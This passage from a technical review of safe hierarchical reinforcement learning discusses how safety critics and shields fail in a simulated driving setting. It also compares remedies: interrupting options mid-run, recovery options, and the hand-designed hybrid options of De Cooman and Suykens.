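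The shield relies on the critic's safety estimates and has no separate measurement to correct them. If a pretrained critic wrongly rates a dangerous option as safe and no longer learns, the agent can keep choosing that option indefinitely. A critic that learns online can correct the estimate, but only after the agent encounters the danger. Underestimates of safety can last even longer, because an option with an estimated safety of 0 never runs. The agent then collects no new data from starting that option and may never discover that it was safe.

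Ascari and colleagues checked their critics by plotting the estimates on the map, where the dangerous options stood out as expected, but did not report the size of the error. The critics learn only from what the program labels unsafe, so they could not have learned about a hazard missing from the rules.

### Danger that arises after an option has begun

The shield in these experiments acts only when the agent chooses an option. If a child runs into the road two cells later, the car continues to the next intersection. The critic may have accounted for this risk, but nothing makes the agent stop when the child appears. The LogiCity experiments could not reveal this problem because the school-time setting stayed the same throughout each episode.

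A constrained Option-Critic could respond faster because its termination function applies at every step. But it would need to have learned a high termination probability (β) for states with a child in the road, and the deliberation cost would have to be small enough not to suppress termination. Neither is certain when such states are rare in training.

A simpler approach would be to interrupt an option when it becomes unsafe. The safety critic can already estimate P(safe|s,ω) in any state, so the agent could check this estimate at each step and drop the option when it falls too low. The agent would then need something safe to do next. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes a recovery policy as an option that can start in any state where the agent violates a constraint, and that ends when no constraint is violated and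 the agent can safely return to its task. For a car, starting only after a violation is too late, so the recovery option's initiation set would also have to include states where a violation is likely.

De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, build safety constraints into each option. They design separate manoeuvres for controlling speed and changing lanes, and the agent learns only which to use. A designer can base these manoeuvres on existing systems such as cruise control, and the car never performs a manoeuvre outside the set. If the designer's constraints are right, they protect the car throughout each manoeuvre, not only at the start. But people have to write the options by hand, which Option-Critic was meant to make unnecessary.
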